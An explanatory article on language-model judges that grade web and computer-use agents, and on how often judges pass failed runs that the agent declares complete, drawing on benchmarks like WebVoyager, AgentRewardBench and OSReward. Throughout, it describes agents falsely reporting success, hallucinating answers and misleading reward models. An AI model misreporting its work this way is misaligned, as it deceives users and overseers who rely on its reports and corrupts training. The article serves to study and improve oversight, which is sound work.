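# Model judges that take a web agent's word that its task is complete

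## What does a judge of a web agent see, and where does the agent's own account enter?

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The person types an instruction, such as an order for groceries or a question about a journey. The model reads the page, clicks, types or scrolls, then reads the resulting page, and continues until it decides to stop. Usually it then writes a closing message to the user. Developers need to know whether the agent did the task so they can compare agents, choose which runs to keep as training examples, and set the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

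Often a second language model, called a judge, decides whether the agent completed its task. It reads a record of the run and returns a verdict of success or failure. The record tends to mix what the website showed with what the agent wrote about it, and the two can disagree. An agent may report that it placed an order when the page displays an error, or when it never opened the checkout page. A failed run that the agent declares complete is a *false success*. A judge shows *deference* when it passes such a run because of the agent's account, although the page contradicts that account or doesn't support it. How much a judge can defer depends first on what its designers include in the record.

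### Why a model does the judging

The older method is to check each task with a handwritten script. WebArena, a collection of simulated websites for testing agents, has 812 tasks, each with its own script. A script might compare an element of a page with a reference value. These scripts need a website whose contents the tester can inspect and reset. They can also fail a run that a person would accept, because the agent took a route or used wording that whoever wrote the script did not foresee.

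This method mostly fails on live websites, because an outside tester cannot query a shop's order database, and prices and search results change daily. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. They could attach a stable list of correct answers to only 22.3% of the tasks. The rest were open-ended, had too many valid answers to list, or depended on real-time information such as air fares. They therefore relied mainly on human annotators, who looked at every screenshot and action and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Because human annotation does not scale, they also tried GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, in place of the annotators.

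Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, faced the same gap on iPhones, which had no test environment or training data. They wrote 132 tasks, had a model judge score the agent's attempts, and trained the agent on the attempts that scored well, which gave a relative improvement of about 75%. When a judge is used this way, failed attempts that it wrongly scores well become training data.

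### The record of a run

A run begins with a goal *g*, the user's instruction. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ of the page, writes some reasoning *r*ₜ, and issues an action *a*ₜ. The browser carries out the action and returns the next observation. The whole record is the *trajectory*:

τ = ⟨o₁, r₁, a₁, o₂, r₂, a₂, …, o_T⟩

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method for producing training data for web agents, represents demonstrations in this form. An observation may be a screenshot or text, often an *accessibility tree*, an outline of the page's buttons, links and fields with their labels. Together the observations record the *page state*.

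In this formula, the observations come from the website, while the reasoning and actions come from the agent. The difference matters for a judge because an action history shows that the agent clicked a button, but not whether the click had any effect. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the agent tried to fork a code repository (copy it to its own account). The page showed an error message, but every judge they tried overlooked it and missed the failure.

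Many systems treat the agent's closing message as its last action, so the formula has no separate symbol for it. In WebVoyager, an action named "Answer" ends the run and contains the text for the user. A judge that receives the agent's actions may therefore also receive its closing message, depending on how the judge's designers log the run.

### What the agent's text is for

The agent writes about its own run in three places, and the text does a different job in each.

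At every step, the agent writes an explanation of its next action. Murty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons that it should click the "buy now" button because its task is to buy a mug. This *stated reasoning* mixes plans with descriptions of the page ("the item is now in the cart"), and the descriptions may be wrong. The text isn't part of what the agent was asked to produce, and a judge can use it at best as a guide to where to look in the record.

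The agent also ends by claiming that the task is complete, for example that the order is placed or the setting is changed. If the instruction was "buy the cereal", this claim is only a report. The run succeeded if the shop has an order for the cereal, whether or not the agent says so, and a judge could ignore the claim without losing any evidence of success or failure.

If the instruction was "find the travel time", the closing message is the deliverable. An agent may open the right route on the map and still fail because it reports the wrong number or none. The judge has to read the message to know whether the agent delivered anything, and must then check that the stated time matches one on a page the agent saw, because the message is not proof of its own correctness. In the notation, the verdict on the travel time depends on the answer as well as the goal and the observations, which are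 all that the verdict on the cereal depends on.

A designer cannot stop a judge from deferring to the agent simply by deleting everything the agent wrote, because the judge needs the final response to grade the answer to a question. Real users often ask a question and request an action in the same message, as when they ask the agent to book the cheapest room and report its price.

The two jobs are easy to confuse. One WebVoyager task asked the agent to search for a one-way flight from Dublin to Athens and analyse the graph of prices for the next two months. The agent replied that it had analysed the graph and that the graph showed the price trends for the route, but it gave no prices and described no trend. The WebVoyager paper nevertheless includes this run among its examples of successfully completed tasks.

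Wrong answers can also look complete. In the same work, He and colleagues sorted the failures in a sample of 300 tasks and attributed 21.8% of them to hallucination, a category for answers that seem correct until someone checks them carefully. When asked how many quizzes a Coursera course had, the agent reported three, which was the count for the first module only. An agent asked for the cheapest product may name a cheap one on the screen without sorting the list. In such cases the agent has skipped part of the task, but the screenshot still contains the answer it reports, so a judge that only looks for that answer on the page will find it.

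### What the main judges receive

The best-known designs all give the judge the goal, but they differ in how much of the page and which of the agent's words they show it.

| Judge | From the website | From the agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge of He and colleagues, January 2024 | The last *k* screenshots, or all of them | Final response |
| Agent Eval Refine (AER) judge of Pan and colleagues, April 2024 | The last screenshot, or a model's description of it | Action history and final response |
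| NNetNav reward model of Murty and colleagues, October 2024 | Model-written summaries of how each action changed the page | No reasoning and no separate final response |
| Simplified judge, 2025 | The last page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree | Actions, with the stated reasoning for each |
| WebJudge, as in use in July 2026 | Key screenshots | Action history |

AER comes closest to writing the distinction between cereal and travel time into its instructions. Its prompt for websites sorts tasks into information seeking, site navigation and content modification. For navigation and modification, the judge is to look at the action history and the final page, with "No need to consider the bot's response". For information seeking, the response must contain what the user wanted or state explicitly that the information is not available.

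The prompt still includes the agent's response for every type of task, so the judge reads the agent's claim even when it is allowed to ignore it. An agent that gives up after a poor search can also write that the information does not exist, and the judge must then decide whether this is true from one screenshot and a list of actions. Pan and colleagues did warn the judge to consider whether the agent's actions were sufficient, giving the example of an agent that never sorted a list before reporting its top items. They used only the last screenshot because adding earlier ones had not improved accuracy in preliminary tests. They thought this was probably because the models of the time handled long inputs badly. Their prompt for Android phones also includes the agent's response but does not sort tasks into types.

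NNetNav's reward model does not use the agent's account. For each step, a language model compares the page before and after the action and writes a short description of the change. The judge then reads the goal and the list of changes, and returns 0 or 1. The agent can no longer pass a false claim directly to the judge, but the judge now depends on another model's descriptions. AER has a similar variant, in which one model describes the screenshot and another judges from the description. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the describing model left out the driving time on a map page and labelled the public transport time as the driving time. A judge that reads only the description cannot detect such an error. Pan and colleagues also withheld the user's instruction from the describing model, because when it saw the instruction it reported details that suited the task but were not on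 the page. That finding concerns instructions, not agents' claims, but it shows that surrounding text can bias a model's description of a page towards what the text leads it to expect.

The simplified judge, by contrast, reads the agent's explanation of every step along with the final page. If the agent describes an earlier page falsely, the judge has no image of that page to check the description against.

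WebJudge first extracts the key points of a task and selects the screenshots relevant to them. This design is still in use. *StructAgent* (2026), a system for agents that carry out long tasks, applies WebJudge's protocol with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, instead of relying on the agents' own declarations of success.

The three 2024 designs ran on GPT-4V, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, which newer models have long since overtaken. AER and NNetNav now serve mainly as points of comparison for later judges, while WebVoyager has stayed in wider use because its tasks became a common test. Murty and colleagues scored their own agents with its judging script and reported a 35.2% success rate for the best one. Steel.dev, which maintains a public *WebVoyager* leaderboard last updated in March 2026, notes that developers of many commercial and open-source agents still report results on the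 benchmark, and warns that those results are unusually sensitive to the choice of evaluator.

In the original data, an agent's score already varied with the model that judged it. He et al. had three models judge the same agents. The agent that ran on GPT-4V scored 57.1% with GPT-4V as judge, 55.1% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 63.0% with GPT-4o. The agent that ran on Claude 3 Opus scored 52.8% with GPT-4V as judge and 61.6% with Claude 3 Opus.

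### The WebVoyager rule for conflicts

The WebVoyager judge receives the task, the agent's final response and some screenshots. According to its prompt, the screenshots are authentic, a language model wrote the response at the end of the run, and the two may differ. The judge should trust a screenshot over a response that contradicts it, but should "choose to believe the content" when the response includes something that the screenshot does not show.

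Under this prompt, the judge must reject the agent's report if the last screenshot contradicts it, and accept the report otherwise. Suppose an agent reports that it added a lamp to the shopping cart. If the last screenshot shows an empty cart, the judge must fail the run. If it shows the shop's home page, nothing in the image contradicts the report, so the rule, read literally, means the judge should accept it. An agent that makes a false claim is therefore more likely to pass if it ends on a page unrelated to the claim.

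He and colleagues do not explain the second part, but one plausible reason is that the judge may see only the last screenshot or the last few, and the browser window is fixed at 1024 by 768 pixels. A correct answer may come from a page that the agent left ten steps earlier, or from text below the edge of the image. If every statement needed visible support, the judge would fail many runs with correct answers. The rule avoids those errors but risks passing invented answers. That risk seems much harder to justify for "add to cart" than for "find the price", but the prompt does not distinguish between the two kinds of task.

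It also instructs the judge not to make assumptions based on information that the screenshot does not present. A model that follows this instruction will reject the claim about the lamp, while one that follows the conflict rule will accept it. Only testing can show which instruction a model follows, and the published agreement figures give a partial answer once the judge's errors are sorted by type.

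### Counting a judge's errors

A judge makes a *false positive* when it passes a failed run and a *false negative* when it fails a successful one. Deferring to the agent's account produces false positives. *StructAgent* compares its judge with human labels on 150 runs and reports 7 false positives and 14 false negatives. It does not report how many runs truly succeeded, so the table below assumes 60 for illustration.

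| | Run truly succeeded | Run truly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 46 true positives (TP) | 7 false positives (FP) |
| Judge fails the run | 14 false negatives (FN) | 83 true negatives (TN) |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 7 / 90 = 7.8%. This is the share of failed runs that the judge passes.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 46 / 53 = 86.8%. This is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded.
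- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 46 / 60 = 76.7%. This is the share of successful runs that the judge passes.

*StructAgent* reports 4.7% false positives, which is 7 out of all 150 runs. The definition above divides by failed runs only, so it gives a higher figure, such as 7.8% if 90 runs failed or 14% if 50 did. Percentages from different papers can be compared only after checking their denominators.

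Precision also moves with the quality of the agent. If *s* is the share of runs that truly succeed, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = R·s / (R·s + F·(1 − s)).

With the recall and false positive rate from the table, the judge has a precision of 87% on an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. On an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, its precision is about 52%, so nearly half of the runs it passes are failures. Precision drops because the second agent fails more often, which gives an equally lenient judge more failures to pass by mistake.

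Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth, can hide all of this. On WebArena, Pan and colleagues' judges matched the handwritten tests on 68.0% to 82.1% of runs. The agent being judged had a reported success rate of 14.4%, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would have matched the tests about 86% of the time. Precision and recall are preferable because they would show that such a judge never picks out a good run.

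The WebVoyager figures can now say something about the conflict rule. He and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with human labels on 300 runs and varied the number of screenshots. With only the last screenshot, the judge passed 47.7% of the runs and agreed with the humans on 75.3%. With the full set it passed 58.3% and agreed on 85.3%. They do not split the disagreements into false positives and false negatives, but the split follows from their numbers. In counts, the judge passed 143 runs with one screenshot and disagreed with the humans on 74; with all screenshots it passed 175 and disagreed on 44. Let *H* be the number of runs that the humans counted as successes. The number of runs passed equals H − FN + FP, and the number of disagreements equals FN + FP, so

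FP = (runs passed + disagreements − H) / 2.

This gives (217 − *H*) / 2 false positives with one screenshot and (219 − *H*) / 2 with all of them, a difference of one run for any value of *H*. By the same arithmetic, false negatives fall by 31 with all the screenshots. If the humans passed 59.1% of these runs, as they did on the whole benchmark, *H* is about 177. In that case, the judge passed about 20 of the 123 failed runs with one screenshot and 21 with all of them, for false positive rates of about 16% and 17%, respectively.

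The fall in false negatives suggests that GPT-4V did not strictly follow the second half of the rule. If it had accepted everything that the last screenshot left open, it would have had little reason to fail so many correct runs when it saw only that screenshot. The steady count of false positives is more worrying. The judge may have taken the agent's word in some of those runs and overlooked a requirement of the task in others, as it did with the unsorted product list, but the totals don't show how many there were of each. In this test, the additional screenshots helped the judge to recognise success but did not, on balance, help it to catch failure.

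## How often do judges pass failed runs that the agent declares complete?

Since the WebVoyager comparison, two larger benchmarks have tested a combined 39 judges against human labels. Both report how many failed runs the judges pass, but neither reports how many of those runs the agent had declared complete. Their results therefore show how lenient the judges are, but not how much they defer to the agent's claim. Studies of the agents provide some of the missing evidence.

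### The first measurement on web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; AssistantBench, which uses live websites; and WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++, both set in a platform for office workflows. Six experts on web agents divided the runs among them and used the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning to decide whether the agent had achieved the goal. A second annotator also labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

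The benchmark tests 12 judges on 1,106 of these runs and keeps the rest for development. Nine are versions of the simplified judge, and the others are NNetNav and two forms of AER. The simplified judge and Lù and colleagues' version of AER both read the stated reasoning, so NNetNav is the only one of the 12 that doesn't.

None of the judges reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. Lù and colleagues explain this as 30% of trajectories being wrongly marked as successful, which is easy to misread as a share of all runs. That share is much smaller and can be calculated from the published figures. The experts' success rates for each agent imply that 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded and 811 failed. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and an accessibility tree, passed 351 runs, of which 106 were failures. Those 106 are 30% of the runs it passed, just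 under 10% of all runs, and 13% of the failed runs.

The same arithmetic gives a false positive rate for the other judges:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Simplified, Llama 3.3, accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
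| AER, GPT-4o, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |
| The benchmarks' handwritten tests | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |

NNetNav passed about twice as many failed runs as the simplified judge that ran on the same model, even though NNetNav wasn't given the agent's reasoning. The two judges also receive the page in different forms, so the difference can't be attributed to the reasoning alone. Still, the result shows that a judge can be very lenient without access to any stated reasoning.

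The handwritten tests rarely passed a failed run, but they rejected 44% of the successful runs. One WebArena task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The test required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and rejected an answer that named the park in a full sentence.

A judge can also have the same precision on two kinds of task but pass failed runs at very different rates. The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but it passed 40 of 197 failed runs (20%) on VisualWebArena and 17 of 296 (6%) on WorkArena++. The precisions match only because agents succeeded about half as often on WorkArena++. The judge's highest rate across the five benchmarks was on WebArena, where it passed 45 of 191 failed runs (24%).

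These errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order. One possible reason is that the Qwen agent claimed success more convincingly in its failed runs, but Lù and colleagues do not test this.

The experts' labels also contain errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which develops another judge, reports that an expert rechecked 30 finished runs from the benchmark that had been labeled successful and rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. If mistaken success labels are common, the judges passed more failures than the table shows.

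### Mistakes that follow the agent's account, and mistakes that don't

Lù and colleagues also read the errors of a GPT-4o judge and sorted them into four categories, with an example of each. They did not count the errors in any category, so the examples show that the judge sometimes takes the agent's word, but not how often.

The clearest case comes from WorkArena++. A user asked the agent to filter a list so that it included a particular ID. The agent failed several times, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The page had no filter applied, but the judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had applied the filter.

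In another case, the user wanted the product page for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row, but wrote that, based on the layout, the item in the requested position was an energy drink. The judge accepted this and said the agent had reached the correct page. Lù and colleagues attribute such errors to the judges' lack of screenshots. A screenshot of the last page might not have helped here, because a product page does not usually show where the item was in the list, and the judge would have needed to see the earlier page.

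In the remaining two examples, the judge credited the agent with more than it had claimed. One agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, put the right cereal in the cart and stopped. It told the user that it had found the cereal, but the judge wrote that it had "identified and purchased" it. The other agent had to find a travel time by car. It brought the time up on the screen but reported that the task was impossible. The judge saw the time on the page and passed the run.

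All four verdicts are false positives, but the judge deferred to the agent only in the filter and product page runs. In the cereal run it overlooked a missing step, and in the travel run it gave too much weight to the page. Making judges distrust the agent would do little to prevent either of the last two errors.

### Newer judges and a stricter definition of success

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on computer-use agents, which operate desktop and phone applications as well as websites. They collected 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. 440 runs succeeded and 579 (57%) failed.

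Three annotators labelled each run independently after reading every screenshot, thought and action. They all agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the remaining runs and settled the verdict, or discarded the run if its quality was poor. These steps were needed because any two annotators working alone agreed only 83.3% of the time.

The annotators counted a run as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even when the answer was correct. For example, an agent asked for a museum's opening hours would fail if it answered correctly from memory without visiting any page that lists them. WebVoyager's rule for conflicts was almost the opposite.

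Under the rule, a false positive can involve a correct answer. A judge that passes the museum run has accepted an account that no page supports, which fits the definition of deference, but the user may still have received the right hours. Passing an order the agent never placed is a more harmful mistake. OSReward counts both as false positives and does not report how many of its 579 failures were correct but unsupported answers. The judges' prompt did include the rule.

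Each judge read the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions for every step. The judges made errors even though their prompt included a warning that the history "may incorrectly claim success or failure". Sun and colleagues report the shares of successes accepted and failures caught, and the two error rates below are 100% minus each share. The last two columns cover a hard subset of 284 runs.

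| Judge | Failures passed, all runs | Successes rejected, all runs | Failures passed, hard subset | Successes rejected, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 9.8% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.4% | 4.8% | 56.1% | 8.1% |
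| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.5% | 2.6% | 76.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.1% | 0.9% | 97.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

On average, the 27 judges passed 23% of failed runs and rejected 7% of successful ones. Most judges therefore err towards approval. GPT-5.2 is the main exception: it passed the fewest failures but rejected more than a quarter of the successes, so a developer who chose it to avoid false positives would lose many good runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct.

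*StructAgent* uses Qwen3.5-27B as its judge, and the model wrongly passed 7 of 150 runs there. On OSReward, it passed nearly three in ten failed runs. The two tests used different agents, prompts and choices of screenshots, so both figures could be right. But a low error count on one set of runs is weak evidence of how the same model will judge another set.

Sun and colleagues do not give false positive rates for the web alone. For the hard subset, they report only average accuracy by platform, which was lowest on Windows and highest on mobile. They also ran the judges on WebArena, where the best judge agreed with the handwritten tests about 84% of the time. Some judges did worse than a rule that fails every run. Part of that disagreement probably comes from the tests, since Lù and colleagues found that such tests reject many successful runs.

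### Runs that look like successes

The hard subset contains 86 successful runs and 198 failed runs, mostly ones that annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers rechecked every run and corrected 18 labels. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on this subset, the highest of any judge, but a judge that failed every run would get the same score. On average, the judges scored 52% and passed 59% of the failed runs.

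Sun and colleagues chose the runs for their difficulty and deliberately included many failures, so these figures don't estimate how judges perform in ordinary use. They are more useful for showing where the errors occur. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 64 of the 579 failures in the full set, and about 60 of those were in the hard subset. It passed only about four of the 381 failures outside the hard subset. About 164 of GPT-4o's 180 false positives were also in the hard subset.

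Sun and colleagues describe the hard failures as runs whose records look like those of completed tasks. Judges that defer to the agent should make their errors on these runs, but the page, as well as the agent's text, can make a failed run look successful. In one published case, the spreadsheet had a plausible formula and the file was saved, but the result was zero. A judge could miss the zero without reading any of the agent's text.

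Other published cases are more consistent with a judge deferring to the agent. In one, the task required the command `git status`, which reports the state of a code repository. The agent's account included this step, but the command and its output never appeared in the terminal. In another, the agent said a documentary was recently popular, but the page dated it to 2017 and nothing supported the claim.

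Sun and colleagues had a model sort every wrong verdict into categories, then had people check the results. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. This was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. Sun and colleagues define the category as accepting an incomplete task, "typically on the agent's own claim of completion", so it can include runs in which the agent made no such claim.

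*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides false positives into three categories: a screen that merely resembles the target, a task that the agent only partly completed, and a constraint that the judge missed, such as "nearest" or a specific date. A judge can make each of these mistakes from the screenshots alone.

Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the 198 hard failures include a false claim. They write that "many" do, but they treat the 57.6% of hard failures caught by OS-Shepherd, the judge they trained, as its catch rate for hard false successes, as if all 198 included such a claim. The benchmark's error rates therefore firmly establish that judges are lenient, but the number of cases that involve a claim is unknown.

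### How often failing agents claim to have finished

Counts of these claims exist for other sets of agents. The best evidence from websites comes from Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once after a change that a competent user could work around, such as a temporary error or a hidden button. They then checked what the website had stored, regardless of what the agent said.

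The six agents ran on models that included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 75% of their failures on the altered sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed, so a judge that accepted every such declaration would have a precision of only 15% to 46%.

The 75% should not be read as a rate of false claims, for two reasons. First, the agent declares a run finished by issuing a particular action, and Yin and colleagues note that this action need not come with a claim of success. An agent can stop and admit that it failed. Second, in 504 of the 3,114 altered runs, the website returned a response that looked successful without saving anything. 70% of these runs failed, and the failed ones make up roughly one in six of all failures. An agent that reports success in such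 a run may be repeating what it saw on the page. A judge that sees the same page and passes the run is not deferring to the agent, since the page supports the claim.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) directly counts how often a system of several agents working in parallel on graphical interfaces claimed success on tasks it had failed. The system's developers inspected all 125 failed tasks by hand. In 111 (89%), the system gave a substantive answer and reported success. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of budget.

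Results vary more for agents that call software tools instead of reading pages. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. The paper identified claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample. Among 1,879 failed runs of coding agents on everyday apps, 75.8% recorded a status of "success". That figure excludes runs where the agent stopped without recording a status, so the share among all failures would be lower.

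Advani also measured how well judges told false successes from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the customer-service runs, no combination of five judge models and five prompts scored above 0.65. These judges read conversations and tool outputs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to judges that look at web pages.

The share of failed runs that an agent declares complete seems to depend on how capable the agent is. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, reports that a small 7-billion-parameter agent reached its limit of 100 steps in 147 runs, while a stronger agent tended to stop early and say that it had succeeded. False completion remains the most common failure for *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a desktop agent that scores 77.5% on the OSWorld benchmark, even though the system includes a component meant to prevent it.

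Training can also cause more of an agent's failures to end with an answer. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, reinforcement learning made a web agent give up less often, raising the share of runs it completed from 50.7% to 96.0%. Its answers improved too, but the share that were fully correct stayed far below the share of runs it completed.

### How much of the error could involve a claim

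These counts can put limits on the rate that the two benchmarks do not report. Let *c* be the share of failed runs in which the agent claims completion, *F*₁ the judge's false positive rate on those runs, and *F*₀ its rate on the other failures. The overall false positive rate is then

F = c·F₁ + (1 − c)·F₀.

Since *F*₀ cannot be negative, *F*₁ can be no higher than *F* / *c*.

In AgentRewardBench, *c* was probably low. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that 707 of the benchmark's runs went over their step budget and that annotators labelled 94% of those, or about 665, as failures. If the full set of 1,302 runs failed as often as the 1,106 used for testing, it contains about 955 failures. About 70% of those would then have ended without a closing message because the agent ran out of steps, although the agent's reasoning could still have contained false claims.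 The GPT-4o judge passed 13% of all failures. If all its false positives came from the 30% of failures that the agent ended itself, it passed about 43% of those. The true rate is probably lower, because the judge probably also passed some of the failed runs that went over budget.

The same model passed 31% of the failures in OSReward. OSReward used newer agents, which more often stop and claim success, so a higher value of *c* could explain much of the increase. The stricter rule about answers, the desktop and phone tasks, and the different prompt could also have contributed. If *c* did rise, a judge's false positive rate will increase as agents improve, even if the judge does not change.

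For OSReward, *c*, the share of failed runs in which the agent claims completion, is plausibly between 75% and 89%, the shares found by Yin and colleagues and in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11.1% of all failed runs, so it would have passed at most 12% to 15% of those that included a claim. For the average judge, the upper limit would be 26% to 31%. These limits are close to the overall rates because most failures would include a claim.

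Even an exact value of *F*₁ would overstate how often judges defer to the agent's claim. A judge may pass a false claim about the cheapest flight because it overlooked the word "cheapest", and it might have passed the run even if the agent had written nothing. Comparing *F*₁ with *F*₀ would not isolate the claim's effect, because agents that claim success also tend to stop on pages that look more like success. To isolate it, a researcher has to give the judge the same run twice, with and without the agent's words.

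## Does hiding the agent's words make the judge more accurate?

Researchers have run paired comparisons, but they removed different parts of the record. Some removed the page and left the agent's account, which shows how well a judge can do with the account alone. Others kept the page and removed the agent's stated reasoning or all of its text. Without the text, one judge of desktop tasks became more accurate, but twelve judges tested on several platforms became slightly less accurate on average. The difference is probably partly due to how many screenshots the judges had and how lenient they already were.

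### Hiding the page

Lù and colleagues varied the input of their simplified judge, running it on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. In every version, the judge read the goal, the agent's actions and its stated reasoning. It also received the last page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree, in both forms, or not at all. They summarised each result as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

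F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The false positive rates below are calculated using the 295 successful and 811 failed runs in the test set.

| Form of the last page | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 | 17% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 | 16% |
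| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 | 20% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 | 18% |

Removing the page lowered F1 by only four or five points. By the same arithmetic, the judge was right on about 80% of runs without the page, 83% with the screenshot and 82% with the tree. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right on 73%, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from the text.

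Seeing the page also did little to help the judge catch failures. With the accessibility tree, the judge recognised about 36 more successes than it did without a page, but it also passed about 18 more failures. With the screenshot, it passed about 14 fewer of the 811 failed runs. Its F1 was lower with both forms of the page than with either one alone, and Lù and colleagues suggest that the additional information distracted it.

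These results suggest that the judge relied heavily on the agent's text, but they don't prove that it accepted the agent's claims, because the actions remained visible. The actions can show that an agent never submitted a form, whatever the agent wrote about it. In the same test, Lù and colleagues also tested whether the judge could tell if the agent had repeated itself to no purpose. Its F1 on that question was 67.3 without a page and 28.4 with both forms of the page. Repetition is easy to detect in a list of actions, so the list was a good source for this judgment.

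The agent's stated reasoning may also have been accurate in many runs. For example, an agent that says it cannot find the product gives the judge a correct reason to fail the run. Lù and colleagues did not test a version with the page and the actions but no reasoning, which they would have needed to separate useful from misleading reasoning.

### Leaving only the request and the reply

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, hid the agent's actions from the judge as well as its words. The agents handled customer support by calling software tools, so the results may not apply to web agents. The design is still useful because it provides the correct verdict for every run without human labels.

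Mohammadi began with a script that always followed the refund procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, then issue the refund or escalate the case. A program then introduced one fault into a correct run and replayed it. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, which Mohammadi tested together with 100 correct runs. In four of the six types, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible.

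The judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge had no information that could distinguish the faulty run from the correct run it came from. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but Mohammadi found that it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults.

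The judge's flags depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated a case because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that could only occur in refund cases therefore appeared easier to detect. When Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on newer software, the judge's detection rate for these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and it still could not tell them from correct runs.

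Mohammadi measures detection as the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. If a fault leaves the reply unchanged, this difference is zero for a judge that sees only the request and reply. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs with unchanged replies and none of the 100 correct runs, a difference of 1. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it missed some of the faults, and the difference was 0.69.

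Seeing the full record helped the judge less with a real agent. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model handle 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw every step caught only 6. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The judge that saw only the reply caught 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 cases that the checker had passed, while the judge that saw every step flagged 4. The sample is small, and one model served as both agent and judge, but the seven misses are the kind of false success that concerns designers of web judges.

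### Hiding the stated reasoning

Sun and colleagues reran 12 of their 27 judges, changing one part of the standard input (five screenshots and the full text) at a time. In one test, they removed the agent's text and left the page in view. For each change, they reported the difference in accuracy and the share of individual verdicts that flipped.

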